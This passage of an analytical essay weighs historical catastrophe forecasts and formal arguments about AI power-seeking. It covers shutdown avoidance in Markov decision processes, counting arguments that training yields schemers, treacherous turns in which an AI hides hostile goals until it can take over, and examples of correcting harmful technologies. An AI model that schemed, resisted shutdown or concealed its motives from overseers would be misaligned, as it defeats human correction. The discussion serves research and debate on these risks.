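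Every country that eventually built nuclear weapons had appeared on the lists of suspects. This is only weak evidence of foresight, because a forecaster who names most of the capable countries will include the few that go ahead. The agencies also underestimated some countries. Five days before the first Soviet test in August 1949, a CIA report still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. Yusuf adds that American intelligence missed China's progress and that virtually nobody expected India to declare itself a nuclear power in 1998.

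*Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, a study of American, British and West German intelligence on India and Argentina from the 1960s to the 1980s, disputes the idea that agencies habitually exaggerate. It found that they did so mainly when they expected an arms race. In 1969, for example, British analysts predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years, and India exploded its device five years and four months later. The study covers only two countries, so it can't overturn Yusuf's conclusion about the total. It also found that more information about intentions didn't necessarily make the estimates more accurate, which suggests the lesson to "judge intent" is hard to follow.

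### Did the forecasts prevent what they predicted?

The forecasts influenced policy. Lavoy reports that fear of proliferation led Kennedy's government to seek a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, to propose a shared NATO nuclear force so that West Germany would not want its own nuclear weapons, and to consider attacking China's nuclear sites. The shared force was never created and officials dropped the idea of an attack, but the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial test ban in August 1963. Fear that India would build a bomb was one of the main American motives for the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons that join the treaty promise not to acquire them and accept international inspections, in return for help with civilian nuclear technology.

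Kennedy's condition, "unless we are successful", was therefore partly met. It is hard to say how much difference this made. The 1963 treaty still allowed underground tests, and American analysts judged in 1964 that the cost of testing underground would probably not deter a government that wanted a bomb. The CIA thought the treaty would discourage most countries politically and psychologically, though not China, France or Israel. If the analysts were right about the cost, the test ban alone can't explain the gap between Kennedy's 15 or 20 nuclear powers and the actual six or seven.

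A 1985 US intelligence memorandum gives two explanations for the slow spread of nuclear weapons. One is that governments had never wanted the weapons as much as analysts had thought, so the forecasts were wrong from the start. The other is that over the previous decade the costs of building them had risen and the expected gains had shrunk, in part because the superpowers cooperated to restrict the trade in nuclear technology. Both can be true, and the memorandum gives no way to tell how much each contributed.

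Statisticians have tried to measure how much the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty has done to prevent proliferation. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, sets out the case for the treaty. Only North Korea has withdrawn, and no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its inspections. But this record would look much the same if the treaty did nothing, because countries that don't want a bomb lose little by joining.

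The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to solve this problem in 2016. As CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains, they estimated how likely each country was to join in each year, from its other characteristics. They then compared members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join. The estimated chance that a country would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members. If those rates held for ten years, about 50% of non-members and 11% of members would start a weapons programme:

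1 − (1 − 0.0665)¹⁰ ≈ 0.50

1 − (1 − 0.0114)¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

This is the most careful study that CSIS describes, but it could match countries only on characteristics that researchers can observe. Governments that want a bomb have reason to hide it, so more of the non-members may have wanted one than the data suggest. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such hidden differences would have to be large to reverse the result. Of thirteen earlier studies, six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. There have also been so few nuclear programmes that reclassifying one or two can change a study's conclusion. The treaty probably reduced proliferation, but nobody can say whether there would have been 12 nuclear states or 25 without it.

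### Counting false alarms

Individual cases can't show how often warnings are false, so some researchers have tried to count false warnings. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, examined 88 claims that regulators had acted against a danger that didn't exist. They judged only four correct. One concerned the American response to swine flu in 1976, when the government vaccinated millions of people against an epidemic that never came, and some died as a result. The others concerned the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease.

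Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, counted 4 false alarms among 88 cases, or less than 5%, but the figure depends heavily on the definition. A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had taken compulsory measures and scientists now had at least "high confidence", meaning a probability of 67% or more, that the suspected risk was absent. About a third of the cases turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain, and the evidence on another third was still uncertain. If half of the uncertain cases proved harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to about 19, and if all of them did, to about 33.

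The definition also excludes alarms that regulators did not act on. Two examples are scientists' past suspicion that coffee caused pancreatic cancer and a small 1998 study that suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of excessive regulation, but it means that the 5% is not the proportion of warnings that turn out to be false.

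The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argues in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) that the reviewers were also too quick to call a danger real, because they treated disputed statistical associations as proven causes and deliberately cautious official assumptions as measurements. If so, their criteria would count some imaginary risks as real, which might explain why they found so few false alarms. A real risk can also provoke an excessive response. The Year 2000 bug would not be a false alarm under a definition like theirs, because the fault existed, even if Quiggin is right that most of the spending was unnecessary.

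Most of the 88 cases the reviewers examined came from a handful of books and lists by writers who thought that society overreacts to risk. These writers presumably chose the examples that seemed most absurd to them, so it is significant that so many failed to hold up as false alarms. But the list is not a sample of all warnings, yet Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with ignored warnings. Their chapter belongs to a European series made up mostly of ignored warnings, such as those about leaded petrol, which its editors chose because harm followed. People assembled the two collections for opposite purposes, so their sizes don't show which kind of mistake is more common.

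### Forecasts of climate catastrophe

In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) collected 79 dated forecasts of climate catastrophe, going back to 1970. By the end of 2020, 48 had passed their dates without the predicted catastrophe. That 100% failure rate is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Rode and Fischbeck put it, people can observe such forecasts "only in their failure". For predictions of human extinction, this is the selection effect that Ćirković and colleagues described, but it doesn't excuse forecasts of smaller disasters, such as mass famine.

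The collection is also not a fair sample of what climate scientists expect. Rode and Fischbeck found that forecasts which mention uncertainty have a smaller presence online, and that scientists mention uncertainty far more often than other people. The public is therefore likely to remember the most confident forecasts, and those that give a confident date are the easiest to get wrong.

Some warnings give a deadline for action instead of a date for the disaster. A calm 2010 would not refute a warning made in 2000 that people had only ten years left to prevent serious warming, because the harm might arrive decades later. Critics who count every such deadline as a failed prediction make the warnings look worse than they are. People who keep announcing new deadlines without ever explaining what the old ones meant make the opposite mistake, since a deadline that has passed should make people either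 more pessimistic about the outcome or less confident in whoever set it.

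## Whether counting possible goals shows what AI will do

Nobody can yet study a superintelligence, so some arguments about one begin with all the goals it might have. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives their general form. If a set contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, then a draw from the set will most probably be an X. Here the Xs are goals that would lead an AI to seek power at people's expense. Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally that most goals are like this. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a similar idea when they point out that many motives are consistent with the same behaviour in training.

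Computer scientists and philosophers have since tried, with some success, to prove that most possible goals would give an AI reason to seek power. But such a proof shows what AI will do only if AI gets its goals roughly at random.

### Two rooms and an off switch

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues developed the first formal theory of this tendency. They used Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning (training by reward). Each has a finite set of states, actions that move an agent between them, and a reward for being in each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the most reward over time.

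In the main example, an agent starts at a junction with three exits. The right exit leads to a room with two spots, and the agent can stay at either indefinitely. The left exit also leads to a room with two spots, but the agent can stay at only one of them. It must leave the other after each visit, so it can at most alternate between the two. The agent can't return to the junction from either room. The third exit leads to shutdown, a single state that the agent can never leave.

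Suppose the agent maximises its average reward over an endless future, and these five states carry rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in some order. Of the 120 possible orders, going right is best in 56, going left in 30 and shutting down in 28. Going left ties with another option in the remaining six.

The general proof works by swapping rewards between states. If a reward function makes left better than right, swapping the two rooms' rewards makes right better than left. The reverse doesn't always hold, because the right-hand room offers something extra. So among all the rearrangements of any reward function, at least as many favour right as favour left. This is what Turner and colleagues mean when they write that "most" reward functions favour an action.

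They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to earn reward from there on, whatever the rewards turn out to be:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent values later rewards compared with immediate ones. V(s) is the most reward it can get starting from s, and R(s) is the reward in s, which it gets whatever it does next. The average is over the possible reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, because the agent must accept the reward there. A spot in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

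The tendency to avoid shutdown gets stronger as the world gets bigger. If the agent can settle in any of n other places and the rewards are randomly ordered, shutdown is the best option only 1 time in n + 1. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who stays alive can reach thousands of states, while one who dies at once can reach only one. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even those unrelated to the game's score.

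Turner and colleagues state that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. The theorems cover agents that see the whole state of their world and act optimally, which trained systems rarely do. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, extends the theory to learned policies. Even an optimal agent sometimes does better with less power. In one example, one route leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to one with a power of 2/3, but with random rewards the second route is optimal two times out of three because the first is usually a detour.

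Counting rearrangements also treats each one as equally likely. Turner and colleagues note that some may be more likely than others, since designers usually try to specify a good reward. Turner goes much further in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), arguing that the field rests partly on confused ideas and regretting the thousands of hours spent proving theorems about power.

### Tarsney's random agent

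In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney examines how much of the result holds without the assumptions of reinforcement learning. He considers an agent that faces a series of choices and chance events, ending in one of a fixed number of outcomes. Each option A gives the agent access to a set of lotteries, L(A), which are the probability distributions over outcomes that it could still bring about after choosing A. The agent assigns each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is, and chooses whatever gives the highest average utility.

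A "random agent" has utilities drawn from a probability distribution that favours no outcome over another, rules out no pattern of utilities in advance, and gives zero probability to an agent that likes every outcome equally. If two options are equally good, the agent picks one at random. Tarsney assumes nothing else about the agent because it represents complete ignorance about an AI's goals.

Tarsney then defines power in several ways and proves how a random agent responds to each:

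- Proposition 1: if L(B) ⊂ L(A), so that A offers every lottery that B does and at least one more, a random agent is more likely to choose A than B, but not certain to.
- Proposition 2: if L(B) lies entirely inside L(A), away from its edges, a random agent chooses A with probability 1.
- Proposition 3: if π(L(B)) ⊂ L(A), where π is some relabelling of the outcomes, a random agent is at least as likely to choose A as B, but may not be more likely.

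Proposition 1 holds because A can never be worse than B, and for some utilities the extra lottery is the best one available. Under Proposition 2, the agent can always improve on B's best lottery by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, because A's set allows small changes to that lottery in every direction.

An example shows why Proposition 3 is weaker. Option B is a lottery with a 1/2 chance of the first outcome, 1/3 of the second and 1/6 of the third. Option A offers a choice of two lotteries, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping the first two outcomes turns B into the first of A's lotteries. But an agent that prefers the first outcome to the second will choose B, and one that prefers the second will choose A, so the odds are even despite A's extra lottery.

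These results support some of Omohundro's claims. A living agent could do nothing and roughly match the only lottery available to a dead one, so survival ranks above death. Free information never shrinks the set of lotteries, because the agent can always ignore it. But almost every real choice closes off something, so one option will seldom include everything another offers.

Tarsney also proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one a random agent will prefer. Suppose there are ten outcomes. With option A, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. With option B, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the other nine at about 8.3% each. An agent that is easy to please, valuing one outcome at 0 and the rest at 1, prefers A, which has an expected value of 1 against about 0.92 for B. An agent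 that is hard to please, valuing one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, prefers B, which has an expected value of 0.25 against about 0.11 for A. Predicting the choice requires knowing something about how the agent's goals came about.

The problem shrinks when an agent could gain near-absolute power. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, so no agent of this kind can do better, whether it is easy or hard to please, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that the theory predicts more if a future AI has a good chance of gaining such power, and less if it has to live among many rivals, as even the most powerful people do.

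An attempt to seize power could still fail. Suppose an agent expects a utility of 0.9 if it keeps cooperating, 1 if it seizes control and 0 if it tries and fails. It should try only if its chance of success is above 90%. If it expects just 0.1 from cooperating, it should try whenever the chance is above 10%. So even if success would bring absolute power, the prediction depends on how well the AI's goals would be met without it. Tarsney leaves open how likely an AI would be to seek power when it might well fail and end up much worse off.

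Power in this sense needn't reduce anyone else's power. Tarsney imagines friends so deferential that they will all accept whatever pizza toppings any one of them suggests, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. People and an AI would become rivals if they wanted different things and neither would give way.

### Useful to have and worth pursuing

*Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, is more sceptical. It points out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve many aims, but Gallow won't try to become a billionaire, because it would take too much time and might fail. Similarly, an AI could have a use for more computers and still not try to get them. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* adds that the argument also needs an account of what it means to promote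 a goal.

Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In a single decision between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, however different their consequences. This is compatible with Tarsney's Proposition 1, which applies only when at least one option leaves the agent a further choice. In a one-off decision, each act leads to a single lottery, so neither can offer everything the other does and more. Tarsney's agent cares only about final outcomes, which it may be able to reach by more than one route, whereas Sia may also care about the route. If Sia wants to calculate digits of π, for example, it might prefer not to break off to turn people into raw material. Once the route counts as part of the outcome, no option includes everything that another offers, so Propositions 1 and 2 do not apply.

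Neither assumption fits every possible AI. A system that cared only about the number of paperclips would resemble Tarsney's agent, while one with an aversion to killing would resemble Gallow's. The mathematics can't show which kind of system training will produce.

Gallow does find three biases in Sia's choices. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, to keep its present desires in many decisions, and to choose acts that allow more choices later. The third bias resembles the result about the two rooms. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize each day for ten days, and the game ends once it takes one. The first prize is its favourite only one time in ten, so it waits the other nine times.

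But a bias towards more choices can lead an AI to risk its own survival. Gallow imagines offering Sia either a safe option that ends the game or a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If Sia survives the round, it gets the same offer again. Roulette opens up more later choices, so a Sia that has random goals, plans ahead and sticks to its plan will probably play. Killing off humanity might also leave Sia with fewer decisions to make, since people constantly give it new ones.

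Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute the bias towards keeping desires. They argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because abandoning a goal isn't a failure to pursue any goal the agent still has. Gallow's result doesn't depend on such a requirement. Gallow compares a future in which Sia keeps the same desires with one in which they change, and finds that the first is usually better by the standard of Sia's present desires.

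Gallow concludes that these biases at best weakly support Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence. The biases make some acts more likely than others without making any of them likely. For example, people asked to name a number up to a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anybody chooses either.

### From possible agents to a trained one

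Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often treat as one. Goal realization is the claim that some things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals. Goal pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic goal pursuit is the claim that such agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. A prediction of disaster needs the third claim, which doesn't follow from the first. Thorstad could use more money but also cares about other people and the law, and so wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even with a guarantee of getting away with it.

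On this reading, Turner and colleagues' theorems show that agents with most reward functions would avoid shutdown, but not that they would pursue their goals catastrophically. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would gather resources at others' expense. An AI that stayed switched on to save the whales would fit the theorems equally well.

Thorstad also changes the two-room example by replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 1,000 states and every state in the example is equally likely to carry the highest reward, the agent will go there more than 99% of the time. The reasoning that predicted resistance to shutdown would then imply that engineers could make AI safe by adding harmless states to its world.

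A defender of the theorems could answer that an intelligent agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad finds this sensible, but points out that it abandons the counting argument. If 1,000 similar states deserve no more weight than one, then the number of states outside shutdown doesn't show what the agent will do either, until someone shows that the agent cares about the differences between them.

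The deeper objection is that an agent acts on its own goals, even if most rearrangements of those goals would lead it to do something else. Thorstad suggests that the theorems matter only if the agent could easily have had the rearranged goals, for instance after a slightly different training run.

Thorstad applies the counting argument to people. Suppose someone can either help an old lady across the street or rob her, and values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. There are two ways to assign these values to the two acts, and one of them favours robbery. If blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 are added as options, 18 of the 24 possible assignments favour a crime. But the person is no more likely to commit a crime than before, because upbringing and character, not chance, determined which value went with which act.

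This is a good objection to treating the share of arrangements as a probability. It offers less reassurance, because people know far more about how children acquire a conscience than about how AI systems acquire goals. Thorstad's evidence that AI can learn morality includes a conversation in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, refused to infect everybody with tumours to speed up cancer research. This shows that the model could recognise a terrible plan when someone described it, but Thorstad's argument depends on the model rejecting such plans when it acts on its own.

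### Counting what training could produce

In a 2023 report, Joe Carlsmith considered a related argument that training might produce a schemer, a model that behaves well in training only in order to gain power later. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn a high reward, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because earning the reward for now is the best way to pursue it. On this argument, there are more possible schemers than non-schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect training to select a schemer. Carlsmith preferred a vaguer version, in which there are "lots of ways" to end up with a schemer and the possibility therefore deserves substantial weight.

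Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 ways to assign a sum to every pair. The network was trained on 992 correct examples. The number of assignments that agree with all 992 has about 430 million digits, and almost all of these assignments give wrong sums for nearly all the other pairs. Yet networks trained this way do learn to add pairs they have never seen.

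Such failures are possible in practice too. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that scored almost perfectly on their training examples but no better than chance on new ones. These networks lay close to the good ones that ordinary training finds, but ordinary training still did not produce them.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that people should give equal probability to every possibility when they have no reason to favour one. The rule gives different answers depending on how the possibilities are divided up. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. If every length is equally likely, half the cubes have sides under 1 cm. If every volume up to 8 cubic centimetres is equally likely, only one in eight does. Dreamland relies on the same weakness, since splitting one harmless state into 1,000 changes only the count.

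Critics of the essay replied that a count shouldn't give every goal equal weight. Some functions correspond to many more settings of a network's internal numbers than others, and simple functions generally correspond to the most. A count weighted this way predicts that networks will learn to add, and its defenders think it still predicts that they will learn the wrong goals. One commenter also argued that learning a goal differs from learning to add. A network with the wrong rule for addition usually fails some of its training examples, but a capable schemer with any goal would pass them on purpose, so more examples wouldn't expose it. The same commenter agreed that counting provides negligible evidence if there are other reasons to think an AI couldn't scheme in this way.

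The weighted version is sounder, but it makes the counting nearly idle. Suppose there are N unintended goals that would survive training, and training is w times as likely to produce the intended goal as any particular one of the others. Then

P(intended goal) = w ÷ (w + N).

If N is a million, the chance of getting the intended goal is about 0.1% when w is a thousand, 50% when w is a million, and 99.9% when w is a billion. We can find N by counting possible goals, and it shows how strong the bias of training would have to be, but the probability depends just as much on w. In the addition example, N was astronomically large, but w was even larger.

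Belrose and Pope go too far in the other direction when they put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less". Refuting an argument for scheming does not by itself show that scheming is unlikely. They do offer some evidence, notably that networks favour functions whose output changes only slightly when the input does, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly at a subtle sign that it could escape. They also argue that a network has no separate component that holds its goal, so "goal" only describes how it behaves. These points lower the probability of scheming, but nobody has calculated by how much.

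The success with addition is also a limited precedent. Researchers could check the sums, and over decades they kept the methods that worked on new problems and dropped the rest. They can't select methods this way for how a model behaves when it could take over, because they never observe a model in that situation.

### Evidence about the training process

Researchers could replace the count of possible goals with an estimate of how often a given kind of training produces each kind of goal. They could train many copies of a model from different random starting points, with small changes to the data and rewards, and test them all in situations that training didn't cover. If nearly all the copies behaved alike, it would be hard to argue that any one of them could easily have had other goals. If they behaved very differently, Thorstad's reassurance would fail.

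Researchers could also measure how much it takes to correct a wrong goal. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay cites an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained a system on a video game where a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The system learned to go right and ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training episodes fixed this. Many other rules would have fitted the altered episodes, but training found the intended one. The result would be more encouraging if it held for more capable systems and for mistakes that the researchers hadn't spotted.

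Detecting a low rate of scheming would take many training runs. If the true rate were 0.1%, researchers would need about 3,000 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one schemer, and they would have to recognise it when it appeared. Because no company can train its largest model 3,000 times, the runs would have to use small models, which are the least able to scheme. Researchers would therefore also need to know whether the rate rises or falls as models become more capable.

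## Whether mistakes would be noticed in time

People would not need to know in advance which goals training produces if they could notice and correct a bad one before it did lasting harm. Societies deal with most faulty technology this way. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up over the Mediterranean within three months of each other, killing 56 people. After the second crash the British authorities grounded the fleet. Investigators put a fuselage in a water tank and varied the pressure until the cabin burst, and by 1958 a redesigned Comet was carrying passengers.

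This kind of correction depends on four conditions:

- People see the harm early, while it is still small.
- They can trace it to its cause.
- They can reverse it, or at least stop it from growing.
- It hurts somebody who is able to act, such as a customer, a regulator or the manufacturer.

The Comet met all four conditions. The crashes were impossible to miss, water-tank tests revealed the cause, grounding the aircraft stopped the deaths, and no airline wanted to fly an aircraft that could break up in flight. People also have to finish the correction before the harm becomes irreversible. How quickly they must respond depends on the danger, and for some dangers even a fast response is too slow.

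### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that adding a little tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking. Filling stations began selling leaded petrol in 1923. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous, and in October 1924 five workers died after breathing the fumes at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. The manufacturer suspended sales, and in May 1925 the US Surgeon General held a conference on the fuel. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that lead poisoning from exhaust would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public and the government noticed.

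A committee of experts then examined about 250 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, and reported in 1926 that there were no good grounds for banning leaded gasoline. It added that longer experience might show otherwise and asked for further studies at public expense. Instead, the industry paid for most of the research over the next four decades. Its leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, held that lead was a natural part of the human body and harmless below a certain level, and that critics should produce evidence of harm.

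The deaths in the factories met the conditions for correction, and manufacturers made the plants safer, but the harm from exhaust met hardly any of those conditions. The harm was mostly small losses of intelligence spread over millions of children, which no doctor could detect in a single patient. Lead also came from paint, pipes and food cans, and since everybody breathed exhaust, researchers had no unexposed group for comparison. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson, who had learned to measure tiny traces of lead while working out the age of the Earth, argued that people in industrial countries carried about 100 times the natural amount. The level Kehoe took for normal was already the result of contamination. The companies that could have acted were making money from the fuel, and the children had no say in its use.

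The United States moved away from leaded petrol partly for a reason unrelated to health. From 1975 most new American cars had catalytic converters to reduce smog, and because lead ruins the converters, filling stations had to offer unleaded petrol. A national survey then found that the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, in step with the amount in petrol. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman reported that children with more lead in their milk teeth did worse on intelligence tests. The government cut the permitted lead by about 90% in the mid-1980s and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021.

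The ordinary response worked, but about fifty years after Henderson's warning. The delay was survivable because lead levels in blood fall within months once exposure ends, although the children already harmed did not recover. If the harm had become irreversible for everyone within those fifty years, the same response would have failed.

### Recombinant DNA

Biologists acted much faster over recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. In the early 1970s some of them planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Nobody had been hurt, but in July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, the ability to make toxins, or DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, scientists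 complied.

In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions matched to the estimated risk. Laboratories would range from ordinary rooms to sealed ones with filtered air, and for the riskier experiments researchers would use weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside. They still ruled out the most dangerous experiments. In June 1976, almost two years after the letter, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into rules for the research it funded.

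Evidence then emerged that the danger was smaller than Berg and the others had feared. In 1977 specialists in gut infections concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, weakened by decades in culture, could not easily become an epidemic germ. Government scientists also tested one of the feared scenarios directly, putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* in a high-security laboratory and giving the bacteria to mice. Hardly any of the mice became infected. The NIH began to relax its rules at the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special containment.

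James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regret it. But the pause did only modest harm, because excessive caution is easy to reverse. The preparedness paradox is less of a problem here than with the Year 2000 bug, since biologists have done vast numbers of recombinant DNA experiments under the relaxed rules without starting an epidemic. That is good evidence that the danger was small, but it doesn't show that the letter was a mistake, because scientists had no such evidence in 1974 and the pause gave them time to get it safely.

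### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands. Organisms build proteins almost entirely from "left-handed" amino acids, and most of their key sugars are "right-handed", according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. Chemists already make mirror-image molecules, which could become long-lasting drugs because the body is slow to break them down. A mirror bacterium would be a whole cell made of such molecules and would be able to reproduce.

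Immune systems, most antibiotics and the viruses that kill bacteria work by fitting the shapes of particular molecules, so many of them would not work on a mirror bacterium, which would be built from mirror-image molecules. In December 2024, 38 researchers warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create one without strong evidence that it would be safe. They published a 299-page technical report with the warning and estimated that the ability to make such an organism was at least a decade away. Several of them had once regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal. The lead author, Kate Adamala, had been one of four principal investigators on a large American grant for mirror-cell research, according to Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*.

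Nobody has observed a mirror organism, so the warning rests on experiments with separate molecules and on general biology. kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* reports that British scientific advisers were uncertain, because a mirror structure might help a bacterium evade immunity but also make it harder for it to infect ordinary cells. A mirror bacterium would spread only if it divided faster than it died. It would find fewer nutrients it could use, which would slow its division, but a lack of natural enemies would lower its death rate. If it divided only once every two days and no cells died, one cell would become about a trillion in 80 days, but if starvation killed cells faster than they divided, the population would disappear. Chemists could in principle make mirror-image antibiotics, which should work on mirror bacteria as the originals do on ordinary ones, but nobody could treat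 every wild plant and animal.

Biologists tested the fears about recombinant DNA with a weakened organism in a sealed laboratory. They could try the same with mirror bacteria, perhaps by making a strain that needed a nutrient found only in the laboratory. But *Mirror Life* (2026), from the American research institute RAND, warns that once a viable mirror organism exists, the knowledge of how to reproduce and modify it could spread quickly, so the test would create part of the danger. Infections might also be hard to notice, since common genetic tests copy DNA with enzymes that work only on the natural form. RAND concludes that the usual approach of watching a technology develop and managing the harms as they appear does not apply. Its fuller report, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, expects few reliable early warning signs.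 It recommends that the United States work with China and other scientific powers, because a ban among allies alone could provoke a race.

Scientists have discussed the warning at meetings in Paris, Manchester and, in September 2026, Singapore. Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall have defended risky experiments on viruses, but they concluded in a June 2026 paper, quoted in Wain-Hobson's *More tedium to call out*, that making mirror organisms does not meet their criteria. In July the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) ended federal funding for the most dangerous biological research. According to a Clemson University summary, the policy's definition of such research explicitly includes creating mirror organisms. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) gives mid-November as the starting date and reports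 objections that the policy could weaken preparation for outbreaks. Those objections concern research on existing germs far more than mirror life. The larger gap is that a funding ban does not stop companies or foreign governments that pay for their own research.

The Mint article credits the halt to five conditions. The field agreed that the harm could not be contained, no commercial money had gone into the dangerous part, the community was small, no state had staked its position on being first, and the pioneers were willing to give up their own work. One case can't show that all five were necessary. The scientists also sacrificed fairly little, since what they gave up was at least a decade away and they kept the useful molecules, whereas AI companies would be giving up products that already earn them billions.

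### One try or many

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would make correction impossible. Their book, in a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, divides the future into a "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, and an "after", when it would succeed if it tried. On this view, engineers can test their ideas only in the first period, but the ideas must work in the second "on the first try".

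Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp division. Cars and aircraft became safer because engineers released successive versions and fixed the problems that appeared, and OpenAI made its models much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 in the same way. They expect AI to pass through a long middle range in which systems can resist control in some circumstances but not others. They place Microsoft in that range today, since nobody could easily switch it off but it couldn't take over the world. They also imagine many generations of parents genetically engineering their children to be smarter. The descendants might eventually be able to defeat everyone else, but people would have had many chances to notice problems before then.

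Even if progress is gradual, some system will still be the first that could succeed, but it can be much less of a leap from earlier systems. Apollo 11, the first attempt to land people on the Moon, worked partly because Apollo 10 had flown a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface two months earlier. Rehearsals are informative when the real event resembles them. A lander behaves the same way in a rehearsal, but an AI with hostile goals might behave well until it was strong enough to succeed, which Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a story about dragons that seem tame until they are all fully grown. Barnett and colleagues answer that dragons don't exist, so the story isn't evidence about anything. That is true, but it doesn't show that AI systems would reveal bad motives while they were weak.

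As a rough illustration, suppose a company trains nine generations of models in the middle range, and each has a 30% chance of revealing a dangerous motive if it has one. The chance that the motive stays hidden through all nine is 0.7⁹, or about 4%. If there is time for only three generations, the chance is 34%. If each of the nine generations has only a 3% chance of revealing the motive, the chance that it stays hidden is 76%. These figures are only correct if the generations are independent, and they would not be if every model concealed the motive for the same reason.

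Barnett and colleagues are probably right that people would notice faults in time if they show up in ordinary use. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. Yudkowsky and Soares have a stronger case that faults would be missed if they appear only when a system has a real chance of taking control.

### Checkpoints

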